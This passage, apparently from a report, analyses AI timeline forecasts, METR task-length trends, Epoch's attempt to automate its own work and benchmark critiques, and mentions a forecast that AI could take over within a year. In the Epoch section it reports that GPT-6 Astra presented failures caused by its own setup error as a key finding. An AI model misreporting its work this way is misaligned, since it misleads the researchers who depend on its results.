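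METR's report was the biggest influence on the new forecast. The forecasting group calculates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures give about the same result, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which makes AI's part 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt both the old model and the new measurement, which may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3, and AI's part of that would be only about 1.24.

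Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause, while Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In April, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that, but in November wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

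### How such forecasts have done so far

Recent forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

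Forecasts then began to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought such an AI would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut the required task length to one year. The group's dates hardly changed in August, then jumped in November.

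Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that went wrong sooner. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time of the forecast managed about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though with a range from about five to 66.

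These revisions are a reason to take early dates seriously, since forecasts by people who study the subject closely have been too slow this year. Exact dates still warrant caution, because a forecast that can move by a year or more after one report, with most of its key evidence secret, could move back after another.

### Whether each model would make the next one easier to build

Ben Horowitz's four unmet conditions for a self-improving cycle concern what happens after AI can do the research. EconoTimes reports that he also cited heavier training demands and limited supplies of chips and electricity. Even if Claude led all the work on the next model, that model could still take longer and cost more than the last.

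One of the four conditions is that gains continue in later generations, which nobody can observe until those generations exist. Anyone who waited for all four conditions to be met would therefore recognise the cycle only once it was well under way. The condition of lower computing needs may also be stricter than necessary. A cycle could continue with rising computing needs for as long as the lab could buy more chips, but its pace would then depend on chip factories and power companies, which makes Cotra's production milestones relevant.

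Better models make research faster, but each further improvement is harder to find, so the cycle speeds up only if the first effect is larger. Suppose the first AI-built model takes 12 months, and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. If each model also makes research 2.5 times as fast, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the second takes 16 months and the third 21. The lab is equally automated in both cases, so the level of automation alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates.

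A limited supply of chips for experiments also reduces the gain. If experiment compute and researchers' labour matter equally, as Cotra assumes in a simple model, making researchers 100 times as fast on the same chips makes the search for better methods ten times as fast. In this model, scarce compute would weaken an acceleration but not prevent it. Scarce compute would limit progress much more if extra thinking could not make up for missing experiments.

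### METR's November capability update

METR's update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, is relevant to judgement, another possible bottleneck. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's task-length tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Progress on tasks with checkable answers continued exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

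METR's task lengths are less certain than the rate at which they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an error that large would move the forecast date for AI completing year-long tasks by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

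Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which task length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. A model might be able to finish any year-long project with a clear goal and still be poor at deciding which project to start.

METR's open-ended tasks suggest that this gap is real. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first result is a direct reason to doubt that these models could run a lab. But "useful" is a threshold, so models could have improved from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones and still scored zero. The labs also have stronger models in-house.

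Newsroom America suggests that judgement might keep lagging because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A lab could partly get around this by testing many ideas on small models and rewarding the choices that worked, but it would need compute for all those tests, and the results might not carry over to large models.

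### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Newer models tested in November also scored below 100%.

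The 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating Epoch, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a research lab, a mistake like that could send people or agents in the wrong direction for weeks.

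Epoch's average also leaves out some of the progress. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. If five kinds of task average 65% and a sixth scores 100%, the average for all six is 71%, but removing the solved one brings it back to 65%. The average can therefore stay steady while AI takes over more tasks from people.

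Epoch's results are consistent with Anthropic's 26%. A person would have to correct every failed job, but AL4 allows that. A lab could reach 90% at AL4 with models that would still fail Epoch's test. Recursive self-improvement would require models that pass tests like Epoch's, because nobody would be there to spot their mistakes.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work to estimate the length of task each company's agents complete 80% of the time. For the same models, extrapolating from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

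The gap is wider still for the most capable model at the start of September. The benchmark method gives it 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. One reason for such a gap is that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can mark, so they tend to leave out messier ones. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

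Twelve minutes seems very low compared with OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. Both figures could be right if agents often manage long tasks but fail at quite a few short ones. Reliability matters a great deal for self-improvement. A ten-step project with an 80% chance of success at each step succeeds about 11% of the time, unless the agents notice their failures and try again. Their ability to do this may matter more than either figure.

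Naam acknowledges three objections: the capability index may not be the ideal basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort the 80% figure. If 15% of the tasks that staff delegated were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%.

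The second objection is difficult for outsiders to test because Anthropic has not released comparable data on how often Claude succeeds at tasks of different lengths. Todd's extrapolation therefore relies on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work Claude leads. The best evidence against early dates comes from the success rates that two other companies publish for their agents.
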